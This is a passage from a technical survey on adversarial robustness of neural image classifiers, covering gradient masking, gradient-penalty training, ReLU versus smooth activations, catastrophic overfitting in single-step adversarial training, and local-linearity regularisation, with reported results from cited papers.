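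Even against ℓ2 PGD, the attack it was trained on, the network trained only on ℓ2 examples scored lower than the network trained only on ℓ∞ examples (74.7% versus 78.1%). Learning thresholds would have reduced its training loss further. Training instead produced a solution that was worse by that objective but actually far more robust, which the objective did not guarantee.

The combined networks did poorly partly because of masking and partly because robustness in different norms can conflict. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this conflict occurs for simple data with one strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, and many weak ones. A small ℓ∞ change can reverse all the weak features at once, and an ℓ1 change of 2 can reverse the strong one. A classifier that relies on either kind of feature is therefore vulnerable to one of these attacks, and they show that no classifier can have an error below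 one half when averaged over the two.

Their networks showed no such masking on CIFAR-10. The "max" network, trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, kept 63.1% accuracy under their gradient-based ℓ1 attack and 83.4% under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. One likely reason is that colour photographs have few pixels that are exactly black or white, so a threshold cannot ignore small changes without discarding much of the picture.

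### Counting thresholds does not measure masking

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, repeated the MNIST experiments with more attacks and ten restarts. Their versions of "max" and "avg" kept 42.1% and 34.9% accuracy against attacks in all three norms. The training was also unreliable. Across the training settings they tried, nearly every network kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks alone. Once they added a gradient-free attack, "max" exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the settings.

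Their own method, multi steepest descent, combines the norms within a single attack. At every step it computes an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move from the current point, projects each result back into that norm's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. Networks trained this way kept up to 58.4% accuracy against all three norms. The best of them kept 70.2% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD and 72.4% under the Boundary Attack, so the large gap between gradient and gradient-free attacks was gone.

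Maini and colleagues also found that the ℓ∞-trained network had many first-layer filters with a single large weight, while the networks trained only on ℓ2 or ℓ1 had none. Across their experiments, networks with such filters tended to be weaker against gradient-free attacks, and changing the relative step sizes in multi steepest descent could reduce both the number of these filters and the weakness. But the number of filters did not predict the amount of gradient masking, since some networks with more of them resisted gradient-free attacks better than networks with fewer.

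This makes sense if masking depends on how the later layers use the thresholds. A threshold filter hides nothing important unless its output can overturn the decision, in which case it may hide an error at every black pixel. Inspecting the first layer can suggest where to look for masking, but finding it still requires an attack that crosses the thresholds.

Masking can also occur on photographs. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on ℓ1 PGD examples. It kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack but 7.9% under the worst of their ℓ1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network, tested at a smaller budget, kept 66.2% accuracy under all of their ℓ1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh had found that training failed to give general robustness if the attack always changed the same share of pixels per step, so they varied this share at random. Maini and colleagues also varied the number of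 pixels, so this precaution is evidently not always enough.

### Searching over on/off states

The linear-region attack jumps between regions at random. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, try to work out which units are worth switching. Their method gives every hidden unit an adjustable switch η between 0 and 1. In place of the ReLU, the unit multiplies the number it receives by

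s(η) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(η − ½)))

where α sets how sharp the switch is. The switches start in agreement with the units' true states at x. The method then adjusts the input and the switches together, to raise the loss of this softened network while keeping a penalty low. The penalty applies to every switch that disagrees with its unit's true state, and it grows with the estimated distance from the current input to the crease where the unit would really change. It therefore pulls the input towards that crease and the switch back towards the truth, and the search settles on a compromise.

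This restores some of the information that a ReLU discards, because s(η) is never exactly zero and a unit that is off still passes on a little of its slope. For a filter with a threshold of 0.3 and a slope of 1.34, the softened slope at a black pixel is 1.34 × s(η), a small positive number instead of zero. The attacker can now compare black pixels to see which would affect the output if brightened enough.

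Yu and Gao tested the new method on a small MNIST network at a budget of 0.2. After normal training, PGD succeeded on 96.78% of images and the new method did about equally well. After adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 4.92% and the new method on 27.93%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 23% of the images. The network and the adversarial training procedure both differed from Mądry's, so the result is not evidence that Mądry's network has many hidden ℓ∞ errors.

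Each step of the method takes about 17 times as long as a PGD step on MNIST and about 6 times as long on an ImageNet network, where it adjusted only the switches in the last layer. The method is not guaranteed to find the right units, because changing one unit's state can alter the inputs to units in later layers.

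## Training networks to have small gradients: ReLU against smooth activations

Adversarial training shrinks a network's gradients indirectly, by fitting the network to attacked images. A method that takes less computation is to add the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so that training reduces it directly. In the clearest comparison so far, a ReLU network could not learn under a strong penalty, while the same network with a smooth activation became robust. One might have expected the penalty to produce networks that only look robust.

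### From double backpropagation to a defence

Drucker and LeCun introduced the penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. The training loss becomes

L(x) + λ · (ℓ2 norm of ∇L(x))²

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They called the method double backpropagation because each update backpropagates twice, once to find the input gradient and once to find how each weight affects it. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) recount in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that Drucker and LeCun had to work out these formulas by hand and tested only small networks, and that several groups later reinvented the method.

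Most of those groups wanted protection against adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio penalised the gradient of each layer separately. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reports that attacks on their networks still succeeded but needed larger changes to the input on average. Lyu and Huang derived a family of penalties on the gradient of the whole network's loss in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015).

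These early versions used approximations because researchers found it hard to differentiate the gradient with respect to the weights, as *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) explains. That paper gives an exact algorithm, but Varga and colleagues note that its experiments also used an approximation, which compared the loss at an image with the loss at a slightly attacked copy. With modern software, the exact penalty takes only a few lines of code.

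### Why the penalty should help

Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attack. If the loss is nearly linear over an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the loss after the worst attack is close to

L(x) + ε · (ℓ1 norm of ∇L(x))

so a gradient penalty approximates adversarial training without running any attack.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested the exact penalty as a defence on three sets of small images: MNIST, photographed house numbers, and letters in unusual typefaces. FGSM examples made using other networks fooled the penalised networks less often than undefended or distilled ones. When the perturbations were large, the penalised networks also generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples.

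FGSM examples worked better on the penalised networks when they were made with those networks' own gradients than when they were transferred from other networks. This limits any claim about the penalised networks' robustness, but it is the opposite of gradient masking, where transferred examples work better than direct attacks. The distilled networks did show masking, since their FGSM gradients underflowed on two of the three datasets.

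Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed 11 people MNIST digits altered with the few-pixel attack from the distillation tests. People agreed with the network's wrong answer for 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network, 2.0% for an undefended one and none for a distilled one. The attack apparently had to change the digit itself to fool the penalised network. This small pilot study provides some evidence of real robustness without relying on the size of any gradient.

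### What the creases do to the penalty

The gradient of a ReLU network's logits with respect to the input is constant within each linear region, so a penalty on this gradient stays constant as the input moves within a region and jumps when the input crosses a boundary between regions. The penalty also jumps when training moves a boundary across a fixed input.

Take the first unit of the two-input network and leave out the second. The margin is

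m(x) = 1 − k·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − b)

with k = 20 and b = 1. At (0.4, 0.5) the inputs add up to 0.9. If b is above 0.9 the unit is off, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty. If b is below 0.9 the gradient is (−20, −20) and its squared ℓ2 norm is 800. The penalty jumps from 0 to 800 at b = 0.9, and its derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides. Training receives no signal about b, which is the number that decides how far the crease is from the input.

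Varga and colleagues point out that this holds for every bias in a ReLU network (a bias is the constant added to a unit's input). In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) derives it for networks of any depth. The penalty can still change the weights. In the example, its derivative with respect to k is 4k = 80 when the unit is on, so training reduces the slope. When the unit is off, the derivative is also zero. At (0.4, 0.5), the penalty is therefore already as low as it can be, however close the crease is.

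Other training images can help, because a unit that is off for one image may be on for another, and the penalty then reduces its slope for both. Training also averages the penalty over a batch of images, which Etmann expects to soften the jumps. But averaging does not restore the missing gradient for the biases. Suppose x₁ + x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 2 over the training images. The unit is on for a fraction (2 − b)/2 of them, and the average penalty is 400(2 − b). Raising b by 0.1 would lower the average by 40, but backpropagation returns zero for b because it averages the derivatives for individual images, which are all zero.

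A similar fault appears in networks trained to solve physical equations, whose losses also contain derivatives with respect to the input. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) finds that automatic differentiation omits the spike in the derivative at a jump. Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, fixed the faulty solutions in that study.

### Penalising the loss instead of the logits

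The softmax adds curvature inside each region. With two classes, the loss gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by −q, where q is the probability of the wrong class. Changing a bias changes the logits and therefore q, so a penalty on the loss gradient does affect the biases if the margin has a slope at the image. If the margin is flat there, the loss gradient is zero whatever q is, and the penalty again has no effect on the hidden unit or its crease.

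A network can also satisfy a penalty on the loss gradient by scaling up its logits, which does not make it more robust. With a margin of 1, q is 0.27. Multiplying all logits by 10 makes the slope ten times steeper but reduces q to 0.000045, so the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of about 600 and no decision changes. The same saturation made defensive distillation look strong. Varga and colleagues observed that the penalty fades as the network fits its training data, which they think is why λ needs careful tuning. Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks do not seem to have saturated, since they gave the other classes higher probabilities than the comparison networks did.

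### Flat at the training images and steep elsewhere

A network with enough units could be flat around every training image and change sharply between them. Varga and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. They took 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x) between −1 and 1 and fitted a ReLU network of five 64-unit layers to them, penalising the output's gradient. A stronger penalty made the fitted curve smoother everywhere, not only at the samples. The best setting reduced the error to about a tenth of its value without the penalty.

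The network could represent steps. When Varga and colleagues added a second point 0.001 to the right of every sample, at the same height, it learned the resulting curve. They concluded that step-like solutions exist but gradient descent does not find them.

This is reassuring about typical behaviour in one dimension, where neighbouring samples are only about 0.02 apart, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks on images. With hundreds of inputs, a steep piece can lie close to an image and far from every other training image, and an attacker needs only one such piece. Varga and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test data, not under attack. They also reported no trouble optimising the penalty with ReLU, but raising accuracy may require a weaker penalty than resisting an attack does.

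### The same penalty with ReLU, GELU and SiLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training. Their training loss was

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/0.225) · (ℓ1 norm of ∇L)

with ε = 4/255. The division by 0.225 converts the budget into the units in which the network receives its pixels. They trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activations, on unaltered ImageNet photographs. These are its accuracies under AutoAttack, compared with those of the same design trained on three-step PGD examples:

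| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 with about 63% of the computation per batch.

Several checks suggest that the 51.58% is not due to masking. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Examples made from the adversarially trained network left the penalised network's accuracy at 63.59%, while the same attack using the penalised network's own gradients reduced it to 54%. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

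To find out why earlier penalties had done so much worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared three activations in the same network. SiLU multiplies its input t by 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Both resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. They took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs in two of three copies, and briefly retrained all three. Each version then received 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with either the penalty or adversarial training:

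| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only 1 point under adversarial training. The penalized ReLU network's robust accuracy was just 6.82% because the network failed to train, misclassifying 83% of unaltered photographs. Hidden adversarial examples do not explain this result, since a network that has them still does well on clean images and under weak attacks. ReLU networks can be robust, as the adversarially trained one reached 31.60%.

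Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so a step chosen using the penalty's derivative may not reduce the penalty. The example with b shows one way this happens. The comparison used one penalty strength, so a ReLU network might train under a weaker penalty, presumably with less robustness. Smooth networks could also collapse without an adaptive optimiser or if the initial learning rate was too high, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

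The direction of the gradient seems to matter too. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradient of a class logit to line up with the edges in the photograph, without limiting the gradient's size. The resulting Swin transformer kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier attempt used a loss based on the gradient's absolute values. Training reduced that loss by making the gradient's sign flip rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network did not become robust.

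### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Adversarial training also uses input gradients to construct its attacks. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues tested whether the abrupt change in ReLU's gradient at zero weakens this training. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with single-step attacks at a budget of 4/255 and measured accuracy under 200 steps of PGD.

They first kept ReLU in the network and changed only how the software computed gradients. They replaced ReLU's slope, which jumps from 0 to 1, with the slope of softplus, Hein and Andriushchenko's smooth substitute log(1 + e^(αt))/α, with α = 10. Robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 34.5% when they used this slope only to construct the attacks, to 35.8% when they used it only to update the weights, and to 36.9% when they used it for both. The networks still computed their outputs with ReLUs, so better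 gradients during training must have caused the gain.

Using softplus in the network itself raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU raised it to 42.3% with slightly better clean accuracy than ReLU. Xie and colleagues also built an activation that is exactly zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, but whose slope rises from zero without a jump. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy. Networks can therefore keep their flat pieces and still gain robustness, as long as the slope changes continuously where they end.

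They obtained the reverse effect with ELU, which is smooth at one setting of its parameter and has a kink at others. Robust accuracy fell steadily from 41.1% at the smooth setting to 33.2% as they made the kink sharper. A version of ELU that stays smooth at every setting lost at most half a percentage point over the same range.

The ImageNet figures come from PGD, an attack that follows gradients. Accuracy fell only from 42.7% after 50 steps to 42.3% after 200, but more steps would not expose a masked gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who tested with AutoAttack, also found that SiLU beat ReLU after adversarial training, but by 1.8 points, compared with 9.3 for Xie and colleagues. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with three-step attacks instead of one-step attacks, so stronger attacks during training may make up for much of ReLU's disadvantage.

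Results on smaller images are mixed. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack, Xie and colleagues found that softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, while SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared activations across three datasets and many network sizes, choosing the best weight decay (a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero) for each activation. With a basic form of adversarial training, smooth activations did no better than ReLU in most cases. With longer training and averaged weights, SiLU had a clear advantage on CIFAR-10. Smooth activations also needed the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation to be exempt from weight decay.

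### How sharp the bend should be

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) measure an activation's smoothness by its largest second derivative in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. A larger value means a sharper bend. The value is 0.5 for SiLU, about 0.8 for GELU, α/4 for softplus and effectively infinite for ReLU.

In experiments with three families of activation whose sharpness could be adjusted, robust accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and it fell on either side. The pattern held for three methods of adversarial training, two networks, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a sharpened SiLU with a largest second derivative of 7 kept 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.69% for GELU, 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for ordinary SiLU. Ordinary SiLU is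 smoother than the sharpened version but did worse than ReLU, so smoothness alone does not guarantee higher robust accuracy.

Yu, Su and Zhu ran each setting only once, so small differences may be noise, although the overall pattern is consistent. They explain their results by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input, and they measured that curvature in normally trained networks. The study supports a choice of activation for adversarial training but does not test whether input gradients become a better guide to nearby errors.

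The range from 4 to 10 is probably not universal either. A softplus unit with sharpness α computes the same function as one with sharpness 1 whose incoming weights and bias are α times larger and whose outgoing weights are α times smaller. The effective sharpness therefore depends on the scale of the weights as well as the activation, whereas ReLU has the same shape at every scale. This dependence on scale may also explain Huang and colleagues' finding about weight decay, because shrinking the scale parameters of batch normalisation would keep a smooth unit in the nearly straight part of its curve.

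### What limited curvature adds

A small gradient can help guarantee stable classification when the curvature is bounded throughout the surrounding ball. Let b be the dual norm of the margin's gradient at x, and let a be a proven bound on the margin's second derivative along any direction of norm 1 in the ball. A change of size r within the ball can then lower the margin by at most br + ar²/2. With these values, the second-order formula from the reply to Goodfellow gives a guaranteed radius instead of an estimate.

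The two-input network shows how the activation affects this guarantee. If softplus with sharpness α replaces both ReLUs, the second derivative in the ℓ∞ norm is at most 20α everywhere. These are the ℓ∞ radii at (0.4, 0.5):

| Activation | Dual norm of gradient | First-order estimate | Second-order guarantee | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, α = 10 | 10.8 | 0.026 | 0.0214 | 0.0219 |
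| Softplus, α = 100 | 0.0018 | about 550 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Softplus, α = 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴² | over 10⁴¹ | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| ReLU | 0 | infinite | none | 0.075 |

With α = 10, the nearby drop affects the gradient at x, so a penalty could act on it, and the guarantee is almost exact. The smoothed network is less robust than the original at x because rounding the corner lowers the margin to 0.28. As α grows, the gradient at x vanishes and the guarantee shrinks towards zero, so a gradient of 10⁻⁴² guarantees a smaller safe radius here than a gradient of 10.8 does.

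For large networks, researchers usually measure curvature at the images instead of proving a bound over a ball. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this for their two robust Swin transformers. The average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both, and the average norm of the matrix of second derivatives was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. In the normally trained transformer, these averages were 28.7 and about a million. Although the two robust networks had almost the same gradient and curvature at the images, their accuracy under AutoAttack differed by 4.5 points. Along the path of an attack, the gradient and the curvature both grew faster in the penalised network, which had trained only on the images.

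## Training against a single gradient step

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each batch of images needs an attack of many gradient steps. FGSM takes only one step, but training with it works only if the gradient at the image predicts the loss at the edge of the perturbation budget well. In an untrained ReLU network it usually does, but training on FGSM examples can make the gradient a poor predictor. The network then withstands FGSM but has almost no robustness to PGD.

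### Why one step is often enough

A perturbation budget may span many linear regions, so FGSM can succeed only if the slopes in those regions are similar. Goodfellow and colleagues expected them to be, because designers choose ReLU and maxout units for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes networks easier to train. They explained adversarial examples as the result of small changes to many inputs adding up in a nearly linear network, and they took the success of FGSM as evidence for this explanation. On CIFAR-10, for example, FGSM at ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

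*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this argument. The network has d inputs, k hidden ReLUs and one output, whose sign is the predicted class. Each hidden unit has a random vector of incoming weights with length about 1 and an output weight of 1/√k or −1/√k, chosen at random. The input has length √d. The typical sizes of the output and its gradient then do not depend on d, so the first-order formula puts the change of class at a distance of about 1, which is small compared with √d.

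It remains to show that the gradient hardly changes over that distance. Suppose there are 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, so the input has length 28. A random change of length 1 at right angles to the input turns it by about 0.036 radians. A random unit switches with a probability of 0.036/π, or about 1.1%, so the path crosses about 114 creases. But almost 99% of the units keep their state, and the cosine of the angle between the first gradient and the last is about 0.99. (The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles.)

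Bubeck and colleagues proved that one step along the gradient changes the sign with high probability if k is larger than about d·log²d and much smaller than e^(d^0.24). They also describe a single direction, independent of the input, that would work in place of the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result beyond ReLU.

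*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a similar theorem for any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The change needed to flip the classification is then at most a constant times 1/√d of the input's length, though the constant grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which has no such adversarial examples.

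Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Measurements on an ordinary ImageNet network, Inception v3, suggest they do so only roughly. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked it with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. With changes limited to 16/256, the single step achieved on average only 19% of the loss of a many-step attack, and the cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the image was 0.13. The single step still produced an error rate of 69.6%, because an undefended network has so many misclassified points near its inputs that even a poor direction often leads to one.

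### How training can weaken the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to train on FGSM examples. Training with equal weight on the clean and FGSM losses reduced a maxout network's FGSM error on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error above 86%. The trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples made from an undefended maxout network, slightly more than in the direct attack. Gradient masking would produce a difference in this direction, though this one is small.

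Tramèr and colleagues explain how training on FGSM examples can cause gradient masking. The training minimises the loss at the point FGSM reaches, and that loss can be low for two reasons. Either no point within the budget has a high loss, and the network is robust, or such points exist but FGSM does not reach them. They call the second case a degenerate minimum.

In the two-input network with the small slope of 0.001 added, FGSM at ε = 0.08 moves the input from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.32, 0.42), where the loss is 0.31. At (0.48, 0.58), the opposite corner of the allowed perturbation region, the loss is 0.80 and the network predicts the wrong class. Training on the FGSM point does not penalise this error.

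Tramèr and colleagues found this behaviour in two ImageNet networks trained on single-step examples. These are their error rates at a budget of 16/256:

| Network | Single step | Single step made on Inception v4 | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on single steps | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
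| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on single steps | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images, so the direct attack raises its error rate by less than five percentage points. Examples made on a different network raise it more, although they use no information about the target. The attack in the fourth column uses half of the budget on a random step and the rest on a gradient step. This works better than two gradient steps on the trained Inception v3, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the image.

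The trained network's gradient had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, so a check for vanishing gradients would have missed the problem. The single step now achieved only 7% of the loss that many steps achieved, and the cosine between the two attacks fell to 0.02. Examples made on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. The trained network's gradients therefore produced weaker attacks, which learning to recognise a particular kind of altered image would not alone explain.

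To address this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not alter. This reduced Inception v3's error under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but direct attacks with several steps still succeeded about as often as before. Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy under its training attack but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

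### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got single-step training to work by choosing a different random start. They drew it uniformly from the whole budget, took one FGSM step from there and clipped the result to the budget. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
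|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

In the runs that ended at zero, the network first became fairly robust and then suddenly lost its robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. They could partly rescue such runs by measuring PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping training when it fell.

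Single-step training can produce real robustness when it does not collapse. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with either FGSM or PGD, then verified them with an exact solver at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The solver proved 96.8% of test images safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the suspicion that random starts help by filling the whole budget with training examples, whereas FGSM reaches only its corners. They moved every PGD training example to a corner of the budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so filling the whole budget is not essential.

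They explain the benefit by the size of the change. If the start is uniform and the step is α, the average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With α = 1.25ε, as in the 10/255 row, the mean squared change per pixel is 0.79ε², equivalent to moving each pixel by about 7/255. The first-order approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance. With α = 2ε, the mean squared change is ε², the same as for a full FGSM step, and Wong and colleagues' random starts failed in this setting. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as the random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping.

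A shorter step only postpones the problem. With the recommended random start, robust accuracy still collapsed to 0% at a budget of 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw two-step PGD training collapse, but only at larger budgets.

### Gradient alignment and a single filter

To follow the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the budget around it. If the loss is linear over the budget, the alignment is 1. An untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85, which is consistent with the theorems about random networks.

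During FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. Within one epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so one step had been almost as good as many.

The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which was small enough to examine. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. This filter's output was negative on most patches of an image, so its ReLU was off there and contributed nothing to the gradient. Adding a little random noise to the image turned the ReLU on at nearly half of the patches.

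This is enough to destroy alignment. For a single filter with equal output weights, the cosine is

(patches on at both points) / √(patches on at the first × patches on at the second)

If the filter is on at 2 of 100 patches before the noise and at 50 after it, including the original 2, the cosine is 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. In the trained network, setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, so the slopes that the gradient missed lay just past the points where this one filter switches on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse of deep networks to particular filters in the same way.

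Their remedy, GradAlign, adds 1 minus the alignment to the training loss. This term depends only on the gradient's direction, whereas the penalties in the previous section depend on its size. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests, even at a budget of 32/255 or after 200 epochs. It takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training because it needs double backpropagation. Some settings do not need GradAlign, since plain FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

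High alignment does not prove that the loss is linear throughout the budget, because alignment is an average over random points. If we add a slope of 0.001 in every input to the 100-input network, FGSM lowers all the inputs and moves away from the crease. A random point has at most a 3.3 in a billion chance of landing beyond the crease, so the measured alignment is almost exactly 1. A stronger test has to search for the point where the loss is furthest from linear.

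### The largest gap from the linear approximation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define such a test. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at x. Their local linearity measure is

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. It is the largest error that the first-order approximation makes anywhere in the budget.

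A bound on the loss follows in one line. For any δ,

L(x + δ) − L(x) = g·δ + (L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ)

The first term is at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of g, by the dual-norm argument, and the bracket is at most γ. Therefore

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε · (ℓ1 norm of g) + γ

The gradient penalties in the previous section act only on the middle term, not on γ. When g is zero, the middle term vanishes and γ, which the gradient does not measure, equals the largest change in the loss within the budget.

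At (0.4, 0.5) in the two-input network, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient is zero. For a budget of 0.05, γ is also zero, so the bound on the loss is 0.31. A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the class is stable within this budget. For a budget of 0.08, γ is 0.48 and the bound rises to 0.80, which is too high to guarantee stability. The bound passes 0.69 at a budget of exactly 0.075, where the class changes.

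γ is hard to compute. Qin and colleagues search for the maximum with gradient steps, which can miss it. A search that starts at (0.4, 0.5) never moves, because the gap is flat there too, and it returns γ = 0. A guarantee needs an upper bound on γ, but the search gives only a lower bound.

γ is still informative as a measurement on trained networks. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples made with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. With one or two steps, γ was of the order of 10, far more than the loss of a confident correct answer. With four or more steps, it was of the order of 0.1. Training against a stronger attack had made the loss nearly linear over the perturbation budget, although the training loss had no explicit term for linearity.

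### Training for local linearity

Qin and colleagues then added γ to the training loss, together with the first-order change |g·δ| at the point where the approximation is worst. The method still runs a search for every batch but needs fewer steps than adversarial training. They used softplus because their method requires a smooth loss.

An earlier method, curvature regularisation (CURE), avoids the search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss, and that the curvature is highest along the gradient. CURE therefore penalises the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a point in the FGSM direction. If the gradient at the image is exactly zero, there is no FGSM direction, and so no second gradient to compare it with.

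Qin and colleagues trained the same network, with softplus, by both methods and by two forms of adversarial training. One of these is TRADES, which trains the network to give similar outputs before and after an attack. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
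| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Local linearity | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

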